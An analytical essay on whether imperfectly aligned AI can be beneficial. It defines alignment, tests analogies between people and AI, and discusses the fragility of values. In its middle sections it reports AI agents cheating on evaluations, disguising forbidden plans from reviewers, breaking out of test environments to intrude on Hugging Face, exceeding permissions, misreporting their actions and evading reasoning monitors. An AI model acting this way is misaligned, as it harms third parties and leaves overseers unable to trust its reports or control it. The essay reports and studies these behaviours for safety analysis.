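# Whether imperfectly aligned AI can be beneficial, and which analogies fit relations between people and AI

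## What counts as aligned, imperfectly aligned and beneficial

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend or in line with what they value. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the concern in 1960, before the term was in use, when he warned that people who put a purpose into a machine should make quite sure it is the purpose they really want. Some now treat alignment as a precondition for further AI development. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, as wanting all AI development to stop until someone has solved the problem.

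People already live and work with beings that do not share all their wishes, such as employees, children and dogs. This raises the questions of whether an AI system that falls short of alignment can still do people good, and which familiar relationship, if any, fairly describes life with such a system. Both questions are hard to discuss because people use "alignment" to mean different things.

To call something aligned is to say that it matches something else, so the speaker should specify which two things must match. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) identifies three senses of the term in machine-learning research. In the first, an aligned system reliably does the tasks its developers set. In the second, it does not create or worsen bad social trends. In the third, it does not work towards effects that people would reject, above all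 a seizure of control. A recommender system that maximises clicks, as its designers wished, is aligned in the first sense but not the second if it leaves its users addicted or polarised. Research that advances alignment in one sense can also hinder it in another. A language model that invents fewer facts spreads less misinformation, but a researcher who fears a takeover may object that greater competence would also help a system with bad aims to hide them.

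### Intentions and values

The narrowest definition in common use is *intent alignment*, which an AI has with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. Suppose a human assistant goes out to buy apples for her employer because she believes he likes them, when he in fact prefers oranges. She is aligned by this definition because she was trying to do what he wanted, even though she made a mistake. More knowledge would make her a better assistant but would not make her more aligned.

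The weak point is the word "trying", because an AI may not try to get whatever its training rewarded. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, but few people make that the aim of their lives. Training might likewise reward one thing and give a system a motive for another.

*Value alignment* is stricter. It requires the AI's own aims to match human values, whoever operates it. Research on value alignment rarely tries to define those values, according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, lists six things an AI could match: a person's instructions, her expressed intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if rational and informed, her interests, and what morality requires. Suppose a smoker who keeps trying to give up asks an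 AI assistant to order a carton of cigarettes. Her instructions and past behaviour favour placing the order, but her health favours refusing. Morality might favour placing it, out of respect for her right to choose. Someone also has to choose the *alignment target*, the person or group whose wishes or values the AI should match, because others, such as the smoker's family, may see the matter differently.

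An AI can pass even the motive test for two very different reasons. It may try to do what its operator wants because cooperating serves its other goals, or because it wants the same things for their own sake. For example, an AI that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world might keep a firm's accounts for a wage, which it spends on paperclips. It passes the test of intent alignment because it tries to do what the firm wants, but it badly fails the test of value alignment. Conversely, an AI with decent values fails the test of intent alignment if it refuses to write letters for a swindler who employs it.

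Two people can therefore disagree over whether a given machine is aligned and both be right. They will also try to achieve safety in different ways. The paperclip machine's good service depends on wages, contracts and courts, and its values would not have to change. Someone who wants a machine with the right values has to get those values into it, and people disagree about how closely the machine's values must match the right ones.

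### Three ways to fall short

A system is *imperfectly aligned* when it departs at all from intent alignment or value alignment. The term covers at least three conditions that need different remedies.

The system may have different aims, as the paperclip machine does, often because it pursues a *proxy*, a measurable goal, in place of what people want. Or it may have the right aims and make mistakes, like the assistant with the apples. Such mistakes are not alignment failures on the narrow definition, but they are a central kind on the task-reliability account. The remaining possibility is that the system behaves well only in familiar situations. A household robot whose charger always stood beside the kitchen door may have learned to go to the door rather than the charger, and nobody will notice until the family moves house. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where the system stays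 competent in the new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

The last condition is harder to detect because models can become familiar with the tests themselves. Großmann cites an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues further trained models on texts describing evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that knowing about tests can inflate a safety score.

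Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure something close to the difference between wrong aims and mistakes. They put the same question to a model, in most cases at least thirty times, and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. If the correct answer is C, a model that always answers B has only bias, while one that spreads its wrong answers over A, B and D has a lot of variance. Incoherence is variance's share of the total error, from 0 to 1. Across science questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires, incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest, though the researchers describe the latter trend as noisy. They expect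 future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

These models date from 2025, and better ones have since replaced them. The method also measures consistency, which is evidence about a system's aims but does not settle them. The assistant with the mistaken belief about the apples will buy apples every time, so the error is pure bias even though the motive is good. A system with bad aims could also pursue them erratically.

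### How much alignment is enough

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Carlsmith calls the strongest form of alignment "complete alignment", in which AI far more capable than people fully shares the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection. He does not think people need this to get the main benefits of such systems. He allows for limits on what a system can do, rules that restrain how it pursues its goals, and the power to correct it or shut it down.

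*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) proposes a lower standard. An agent has *bounded alignment* if its behaviour is almost always acceptable, though not necessarily optimal, to almost everyone it interacts with or affects. Minai, a computer engineer, models the idea on bounded rationality, the theory that decision-makers with limited time and information settle for choices that are good enough. He would hold generally intelligent machines to no higher standard than people hold well-behaved humans and trained animals, partly because he thinks the abilities that make such machines useful also make them unsafe.

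Because the definition concerns behaviour, a machine with very strange aims can meet it. The word "almost" also allows for exceptions. A dog that behaves well 999 times in 1,000 is a good dog, but an AI system with the same record and ten million conversations a day would misbehave ten thousand times a day. Großmann makes the general point that rare failures can add up to a substantial risk at scale. The definition also sets no limit on how bad the exceptions may be, so bounded alignment cannot guarantee that a system is harmless. A system that runs a power grid could do far more damage at its worst than a trained dog could. Minai does not regard bounded alignment as permanent, since the agent and its surroundings both change, and he expects that people and such agents will have to keep adjusting to each other.

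### Useful, benign and beneficial

A system is *useful* when its users do better at some task than they would without it. It is *benign* when it does people no serious harm, whether or not it helps them. It is *beneficial* when it leaves people better off overall than they would be under some stated alternative. A calculator that shows only zeros is benign but useless, while a program that writes convincing fraudulent letters is useful to the fraudster but harms the people who are deceived. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) leaves open whether removing harm amounts to promoting good. Carlsmith distinguishes avoiding harm from gaining benefits, since people could avoid losing control of AI by giving up its main benefits, an outcome he calls "costly non-failure".

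None of these properties follows from alignment, or from the lack of it. Großmann observes that an aligned system can do harm by accident, and a misaligned one may harm nobody. He concludes that one must fix the alignment target in advance, because otherwise any bad result could be called misalignment afterwards. He imagines an AI that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time, it did well. If transformers later caused a disaster, someone judging by results alone would call the same act a failure of alignment.

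Whether an AI is beneficial depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that doctors who read scans miss eight tumours in a hundred, an imperfect AI misses five, and an aligned AI would miss two. The imperfect AI is beneficial compared with no AI and harmful compared with the aligned one. Which comparison matters depends on which options are available. If nobody can build the aligned AI, its miss rate is irrelevant, but if it will be ready next year, a hospital has a reason to wait.

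The word also needs a group of people. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, would replace the question whether a system is aligned with the question whether it is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* gives that a definite shape, with four parties: the AI agent, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours

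- the agent over the user or over society,
- the developer over the user or over society,
- the user over society, or society over the user.

Two further failures, harm to the user and harm to society with no gain to anyone, bring the total to eight. Much depends on the meaning of "disproportionately", which the paper leaves to principles that a society would have to agree on through a fair process.

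### Three cases

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on users' ratings, and it learns to flatter because users give higher marks to answers that praise them. A woman shows it a weak business plan, and it tells her the plan is brilliant. The chatbot has failed to do what she intended if she wanted an honest opinion, but not if she only wanted encouragement. Gabriel notes that people have preferences for things that harm them, and her rating reveals such a preference. The chatbot is no use to her for judging the plan. It is benign in most conversations, but not when she borrows against her house to fund the plan. If the praise also keeps her subscribed, the developer gains at her expense. People also disagree about how to fix this. Jha and colleagues point out that a model with a firmer grasp of the facts can contradict its users more easily but may also become more aware of its own situation,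 which worries people who fear an AI takeover.

A route planner can have different priorities from the driver's and still benefit her. Suppose she wants the fastest way home, but the planner, which the city paid for, keeps cars away from schools. The drive takes 40 minutes with a paper map, 30 with a planner that only looks for the fastest route, and 33 with the city's planner. The city's planner does not match her wishes, but it is useful and benign. It is beneficial to her compared with the map, though not compared with the fastest-route planner. Families near the schools do better with the city's planner than with the fastest-route one. LaCroix counts unequal information as a source of misalignment separate from badly chosen objectives. In this example, much depends on whether the driver knows about the school rule, because she can't allow for it if the screen just labels her route "fastest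 route".

The third case is a capable agent that cheats on a test. Gabriel retells an early example, in which an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points circled endlessly, collecting a high score, and never finished the race. That agent had no notion of what its makers meant, but recent agents may have. Großmann describes an investigation by the evaluation group METR into an attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack and carried on. One wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. If such statements reflect what drove the behaviour, the excuse in the apples and oranges case does not apply to these agents.

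Cheating also does damage that flattery and detours do not. A programmer whose coding agent rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program is worse off than she would be without the agent, because she believes the program works. People also use tests to find out whether a system is aligned, so an agent that cheats on them makes the evidence about the rest of its conduct unreliable.

### How to test an analogy

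No one has yet lived with AI systems much more capable than people, so arguments about them rely on analogies. In an argument from analogy, we observe that two things are alike in some ways and that one has a further feature, and we conclude that the other probably has it too. The similarities must be relevant to the conclusion, and a relevant difference defeats it. For example, two cars of the same make and age will probably need the same repairs. That both are red doesn't strengthen this conclusion, because colour doesn't affect repairs. If one has a new engine, we can no longer conclude that they will have the same engine trouble, but we can still expect them to rust similarly.

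LaCroix compares delegating a task to an AI with the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one person, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, who has his own goals and knows things the principal does not. With AI, too, the objectives can diverge and the person in charge cannot see everything, so LaCroix infers that the same kind of trouble will arise. One difference he identifies is that human agents come with values, whereas an AI's "values" are whatever objective its programmers wrote. In the idealised economic model, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes even a self-interested agent serve her, so conflicting goals alone do not cause the problem. LaCroix argues that with AI they can, because nobody can write down an objective completely and correctly.

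The difference LaCroix draws between AI and human agents is open to challenge. Minai cites work by Mazeika and colleagues, who report that large language models develop coherent value systems as they get larger, including some values their developers would not have chosen. If so, an AI resembles a human agent more than LaCroix allows. The analogy could hold in that respect without showing that wages or contracts would work on an AI, since these only motivate an agent that wants something they can provide.

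Five questions bring out the differences most likely to matter when the comparison is between people and AI.

1. Which party is stronger? A dog with odd priorities is safe to keep largely because its owner controls the food and the door. Minai concedes that if AI agents become significantly more intelligent than humans, people may be no more able to constrain their attitudes than chimpanzees are to constrain human ones. Strength can also change hands by consent. Carlsmith points out that a rogue system has an easier time if people have already put AI in charge of computer security or the police.

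2. Who shaped the other's motives, and how? Breeders work on a population over generations, parents on a child over years, and employers mostly take people as they find them. Minai complains that AI developers first build a "wild" model from huge amounts of data and only then try to civilise it, whereas children learn values in stages, as their abilities grow. A comparison with upbringing reassures only to the extent that developers do something like bringing up.

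3. Does each need the other? The paperclip machine kept honest accounts because it wanted the wage, and the firm paid because it wanted the accounts. Carlsmith assumes that human abilities will become radically uncompetitive with those of advanced AI, in which case the firm would still need the machine long after the machine had stopped needing the firm.

4. Can each read the other's motives? People understand why a bee stings, Minai writes, because they too fight back when attacked. Shared biology and similar drives make animals at least partly legible, and he expects AI agents to be far harder to read, which is why he wants engineers to build them more like animals. The difficulty may be one-sided. Carlsmith thinks AI systems might come to have better models of what people would really want than people have themselves.

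5. Whose welfare counts? *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* assumes that the assistants it discusses have no moral standing, so only effects on people enter its reckoning. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, name two dangers that AI development should avoid: unaligned systems that threaten humanity, and the mistreatment of systems that merit moral consideration. If AI systems do have welfare of their own, Carlsmith writes, the methods for controlling them begin to look like the confinement and surveillance of unpaid workers. An arrangement modelled on livestock or servants might then suit people very well and still be a bad one.

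## What today's imperfectly aligned systems show

People already work with AI systems that do not always try to do what their operators want, so the record of 2025 and 2026 is the most direct evidence on whether such systems can be useful. AI companies report large gains in output from these systems, but they also report that some cheated on tasks, misdescribed their work and broke into other firms' computers. The record is much stronger evidence that AI systems are useful now despite imperfect alignment than that they will remain so as they improve.

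### Gains in output

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic calls the figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines came from other automated tools.

The share of code that AI writes does not by itself show a benefit. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain because counting lines ignores quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported about four times the output they would have had without AI, and Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. In April, Claude made over 800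 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and one engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude, and describe its own staff. There is also good evidence of demand outside the company. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used its coding tool, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. People can keep using a tool that serves them badly, as the woman with the flattering chatbot did, but so many programmers are unlikely to have been wrong about whether Claude Code helped them at all.

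### Agents that repaired other models

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could do alignment research. It covered ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents worked on small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score from a separate evaluator. The agents could see one another's results and repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

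The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect, gains 0.45 of a possible 0.60, closing 75% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. A method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved, which made it hard to succeed by overfitting a single test.

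For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. That comparison favours the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results.

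The repairs may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Their scores for this fell in all ten cases, in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the check for lost ability could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers also did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

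The agents were imperfectly aligned. A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of their 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model so that random variation might raise its score. In eight, it disguised a forbidden plan to try to get it past a reviewer. None of the cheating methods became a reported result, because the researchers had kept the test questions out of reach, required approval of all code and searched the agents' logs afterwards. The useful results came from the agents and these checks together. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

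### Cheating, intrusion and a cancelled release

Cheating can make it hard to measure how useful a system is. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test or uses strategies that the task forbids. It caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats those attempts.

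| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. A manager deciding whether to give the model a thirty-hour job would learn little from them. METR also cautions that how often a model cheats can depend on the wording of prompts and instructions.

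In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose platform AI developers use to share models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses, in environments it meant to keep off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way out of these environments and were mostly looking for help with the test. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that a separate investigation by METR found that about 700 agents took part and about 1,200 exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel.

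OpenAI attributes the attack partly to training, which had reinforced some elaborate forms of cheating. The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed from cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. It did not, so the intrusion did not improve their scores. Some of the agents that recognised the attack as outside their task stopped, and some refused to join in.

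In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to offer in ChatGPT from October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that in tests the model exceeded its permissions and sometimes misreported its actions. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was also better at finishing difficult work than earlier models, which were more inclined to stop short. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off. An agent that pushes through obstacles gets more done, but it may also push through limits that someone set on purpose.

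OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems and had cut off their internet access. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's published safety assessment, in which the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

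### Does "useful now" imply "useful later"?

The argument from this record to the future has five steps:

1. Today's systems are imperfectly aligned.
2. Today's systems are useful.
3. So a system can be both imperfectly aligned and useful.
4. More capable systems will resemble today's in whatever keeps the misalignment from spoiling the usefulness.
5. So more capable systems that are imperfectly aligned will be useful too.

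It is hard to deny that today's systems are imperfectly aligned. Confusing instructions may explain some of the cheating, but not the conduct of agents that noted they were exceeding their task and then continued.

There is also good evidence that today's systems are useful, in the narrow sense of helping users with some task. Whether they are beneficial also depends on how they affect other people. Anthropic's figures measure what its staff gained but not harm to anyone else. Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion even though it had no part in OpenAI's tests.

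Imperfectly aligned AI can therefore be useful, but this is a modest result. A man who drives home drunk and arrives safely has shown that it can be done. To judge whether he should do it again, we would need to know why he arrived safely, and the same goes for AI systems. The argument therefore depends on its fourth step, which there are two reasons to doubt.

People could notice what the systems were doing and stop them, but they were slow to do so. An OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that staff on call decided the test could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI made repairs and restarted the tests. It connected the intrusion at Hugging Face with its own agents only on 20 July,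 four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI had not been running its usual monitors of the models' written reasoning on these tests. It believes those monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

The company responded faster the next time. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run ended about two and a half hours later.

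In both cases the agents left plenty of evidence and OpenAI could still shut them down, but a more capable system might leave less evidence. METR finds it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggests that OpenAI would also have caught something worse. For the same reason, METR might become more worried if a later model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. There are already hints of this. When OpenAI assessed GPT-6.2 Astra, it found more signs than before that the model could tell when it was being tested, and in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi concludes that such monitoring will soon be of little use where it matters, though he accepts that monitors which see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

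The other reason is selection. Carlsmith points out that developers do not deploy visibly useless systems. We would therefore expect the systems in public use to look useful whether or not misalignment usually does harm. Suppose a developer builds ten models and drops three because they ignore instructions too often to be usable. Of the seven it releases, five work well, and two work well except that they conceal their mistakes. The public sees seven useful models and may infer that misalignment rarely matters, though it never saw the three worst models and can't tell that two of the seven conceal their mistakes.

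The filter protected users in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. A defender of the argument can fairly say that developers will keep filtering, so future products will be useful too. But a filter removes only the faults that somebody can see. It is also applied at release, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

### Learning from small failures

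A defender of the argument can also appeal to the history of engineering. Air travel became very safe over decades as investigators worked out why particular aircraft had crashed, and manufacturers and regulators changed designs and procedures in response. This did not require anyone to prove in advance that aircraft could not crash. On this view, the AI incidents of 2026 are comparable to early plane crashes, and it is good that they happened while the systems were still fairly weak.

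OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a correction. During limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks, the company saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed, and it withdrew the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows a whole task, whereas older controls judged one action at a time. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks. It published this account on 20 July, the same day that it traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents, so one part of the company had not yet applied what another had learned.

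OpenAI also based a test on the Hugging Face incident. It measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, did so 48% of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found the reverse in a different test of the same two models. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated exercises GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and the model may have realised it was in a simulation, so the figures do not predict how it behaves in ordinary use. They do suggest that OpenAI removed the behaviour its new test looked for without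 removing a more general readiness to exceed instructions. Anthropic had a similar experience with security incidents involving its own models. Its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe, and it too has since added tests for the behaviour.

Automated research might speed up such corrections. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that model's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. The method only works on failures that people can already measure. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only during work that lasts days, in which case alignment could improve more slowly than ability. Anthropic says rare faults could also compound as models build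 their successors. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* quotes OpenAI's view that alignment and monitoring are not good enough for companies to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

The comparison with aircraft also has a weakness, because correcting a model can make its faults harder to find, whereas finding cracks in a wing does not make similar cracks harder to find. A model that developers train until it stops failing a test may have lost the fault or learned to hide it. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing what to train on. METR credits OpenAI for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning, because such penalties could lead a model to conceal its intentions. This practice preserves some of the evidence developers need to correct a model, but it leaves bad reasoning in place where they can read it.

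## Whether a small error in an AI's values stays small

Correcting an AI system removes some of its faults, but nobody yet knows how to remove them all. The remaining faults may be tolerable if a small error in an AI's aims leads to only a small loss. But some researchers think that once an AI is powerful enough, narrowly missing human values would be about as bad as missing them completely.

### The fragility argument

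Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case for this view in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. The argument can be put like this:

1. What people value has many parts, and losing certain single parts would make the rest worthless.
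2. A strong optimiser, a system that searches very widely for whatever best achieves its goal, will give up anything the goal omits to get slightly more of what the goal includes.
3. An AI whose values nearly match human values may still lack one of the crucial parts.
4. A sufficiently powerful AI will bring about the future that its goal ranks highest.
5. So an AI whose values nearly match human values may bring about a worthless future.

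Yudkowsky gives three examples of crucial parts of human values. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends, but not actually doing either, would settle for the feeling. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries that nobody would be there to enjoy, although Yudkowsky is not sure that this is possible. He thinks more than one omission would do this much damage, though not every omission would.

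Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent machine would not necessarily find endless repetition pointless, because boredom is a product of human evolution and other minds need not share it. Most goal-seeking systems would explore only while exploring helped them find something better, and would then repeat the best thing they had found. Greater intelligence would make them better at this without giving them a reason to stop.

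Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the example of novelty in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use it to show that an AI could share most human values and still produce a catastrophe. They do not expect anyone to build an AI that shares every human value except novelty, because engineers skilled enough to do so could almost certainly keep the AI from acting before they had finished.

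### An example with two goods

Suppose a town has 100 hectares to divide between housing, *a*, and parks, *b*, and that the true value of a plan to the townspeople is

value = √a + √b, where a + b = 100

Because of the square roots, each extra hectare given to either good adds less value than the one before. The best plan gives 50 hectares to each, for a total value of 14.14.

Now suppose an AI draws up the plan and gives housing slightly too much weight, maximising 0.6√a + 0.4√b. It will make *a* (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 times as large as *b*, which gives 69.2 hectares of housing and 30.8 of parks. The value of this plan is 13.87, only 2% below the best. The loss is small because, near the even split, a hectare of housing is worth almost the same as a hectare of parks, so moving a few hectares from one to the other barely changes the total. The loss grows faster than the error. With weights of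 0.7 and 0.3, the error is twice as large, but the loss is 7%.

An AI whose goal omits parks will build on all 100 hectares, for a value of 10. If the land was evenly split between parks and buildings to begin with, the AI's changes leave the town worse off.

The harm from the omission depends on how value falls as a good runs out. Suppose value is instead log a + log b, which suits goods that people cannot do without, such as food and drinking water. An AI with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 then splits the 100 units 60 to 40, and little is lost. But an AI that ignores *b* will push it towards zero, and log b then falls without limit. We can compare the two cases by finding how many units, evenly split, would be as good as the AI's plan for all 100.

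| AI's weights on a and b | Value, if √a + √b | Equivalent units, if √a + √b | Equivalent units, if log a + log b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 14.14 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 13.87 | 96 | 98 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 11.04 | 61 | 60 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 10.10 | 51 | 20 |
| 1 and 0 | 10.00 | 50 | 0 |

The two cases barely differ while the AI gives both goods substantial weight, but the difference grows as the weight on *b* approaches zero. The worst possible error wastes half the town's land with square roots and all of it with logarithms. With logarithms, even an AI that gives *b* a weight of 0.01 wastes four fifths of the land.

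Because log a + log b equals log(a × b), the logarithmic case ranks plans as if the two goods were multiplied. Yudkowsky's examples assume something similar. On his view, discoveries that nobody experiences are worth nothing, however many there are, just as any number multiplied by zero is zero. Multiplication is plausible for consciousness but much less so for music, since a world without music could still contain a great deal of good. The first premise of the fragility argument is therefore a claim about which human values multiply rather than add, and Yudkowsky's three examples do not show that many do.

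### When leaving something out is ruinous

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result. They describe the world by *L* attributes and assume that people want more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot receives a goal that includes only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*. It then keeps changing the world until it can do no better on that goal.

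The first result is that if this process settles down, every attribute the goal leaves out ends at its minimum. If any of it were left, the AI could use up a little more to gain something it was told to pursue. In the town, an AI told only to build housing would keep building until no parks remained. This need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable.

The main theorem says when the loss has no limit. It requires two conditions:

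- If the world changes far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. In mathematical terms, the set of possible states with at least a given utility is always compact. This tends to hold when each further unit of an attribute is worth less, or costs more, than the last.
- At least one attribute that the goal omits can fall low enough.

If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the robot will eventually push people below any given level of utility, however low. This is true whichever attributes the goal mentions, so even a goal that covers 99 attributes out of 100 offers no protection. The first condition is also necessary, because where it fails, a robot could fully pursue some incomplete goal while utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

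Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they give it a goal that includes only the first two. Total utility rises at first, levels off, and then falls below its starting point, so a trial that ended early would have shown only the gains. The same happens with any other pair of attributes.

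The theorem makes part of the fragility argument precise. It covers only goals that omit something, so it does not apply to an AI that values everything people value but in slightly wrong proportions. The second condition can also fail. In the square-root version of the town, parks cannot fall below zero hectares and people can live without them, so the loss stops at 29%. If a law protected 20 hectares of parks, the town's value under the housing AI would be 13.42, a loss of only 5%. The theorem also assumes that the robot pursues the same goal for ever, whatever people think of the results.

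### Holding things still, and changing the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that relaxing these assumptions helps. One remedy is to forbid the AI to change any attribute that its goal omits. Any gain by its own measure is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed. But in a town with no spare land, an AI that may not touch the parks cannot build housing. It is also hard to tell an AI to leave alone the many things that nobody has managed to list.

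The other remedy is to let people revise the goal at regular intervals. Suppose the town starts with 20 hectares of housing and 80 of parks, a value of 13.42, and tells its AI to build housing. Converting the first 30 hectares of parks raises the value to 14.14. Converting another 30 lowers it back to 13.42, and converting all the parks lowers it to 10. An AI with a badly incomplete goal therefore benefits the town if somebody stops it before it has converted 60 hectares.

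To choose a goal, people compare how much utility each attribute would add for the resources it uses:

sensitivity = (extra utility from a little more of the attribute) / (extra resources it takes up)

In the town, the sensitivity is 1/(2√a) for housing and 1/(2√b) for parks, where a and b are the hectares of each. At the start it is 0.112 for housing and 0.056 for parks, so housing is the right goal. At 50 hectares each, the two sensitivities are equal and the AI should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the goal always consists of the most sensitive attributes, each step makes people better off until the sensitivities are equal.

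The proof relies on strong assumptions. The robot must not waste resources, so it may reduce an omitted attribute only to gain more of the attributes in its goal. Without this assumption, it might destroy a great deal for almost no gain, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off at once. It must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must not stop them from changing its goal. Neither remedy alone is certain to reach the best possible outcome, but a combination of the two is.

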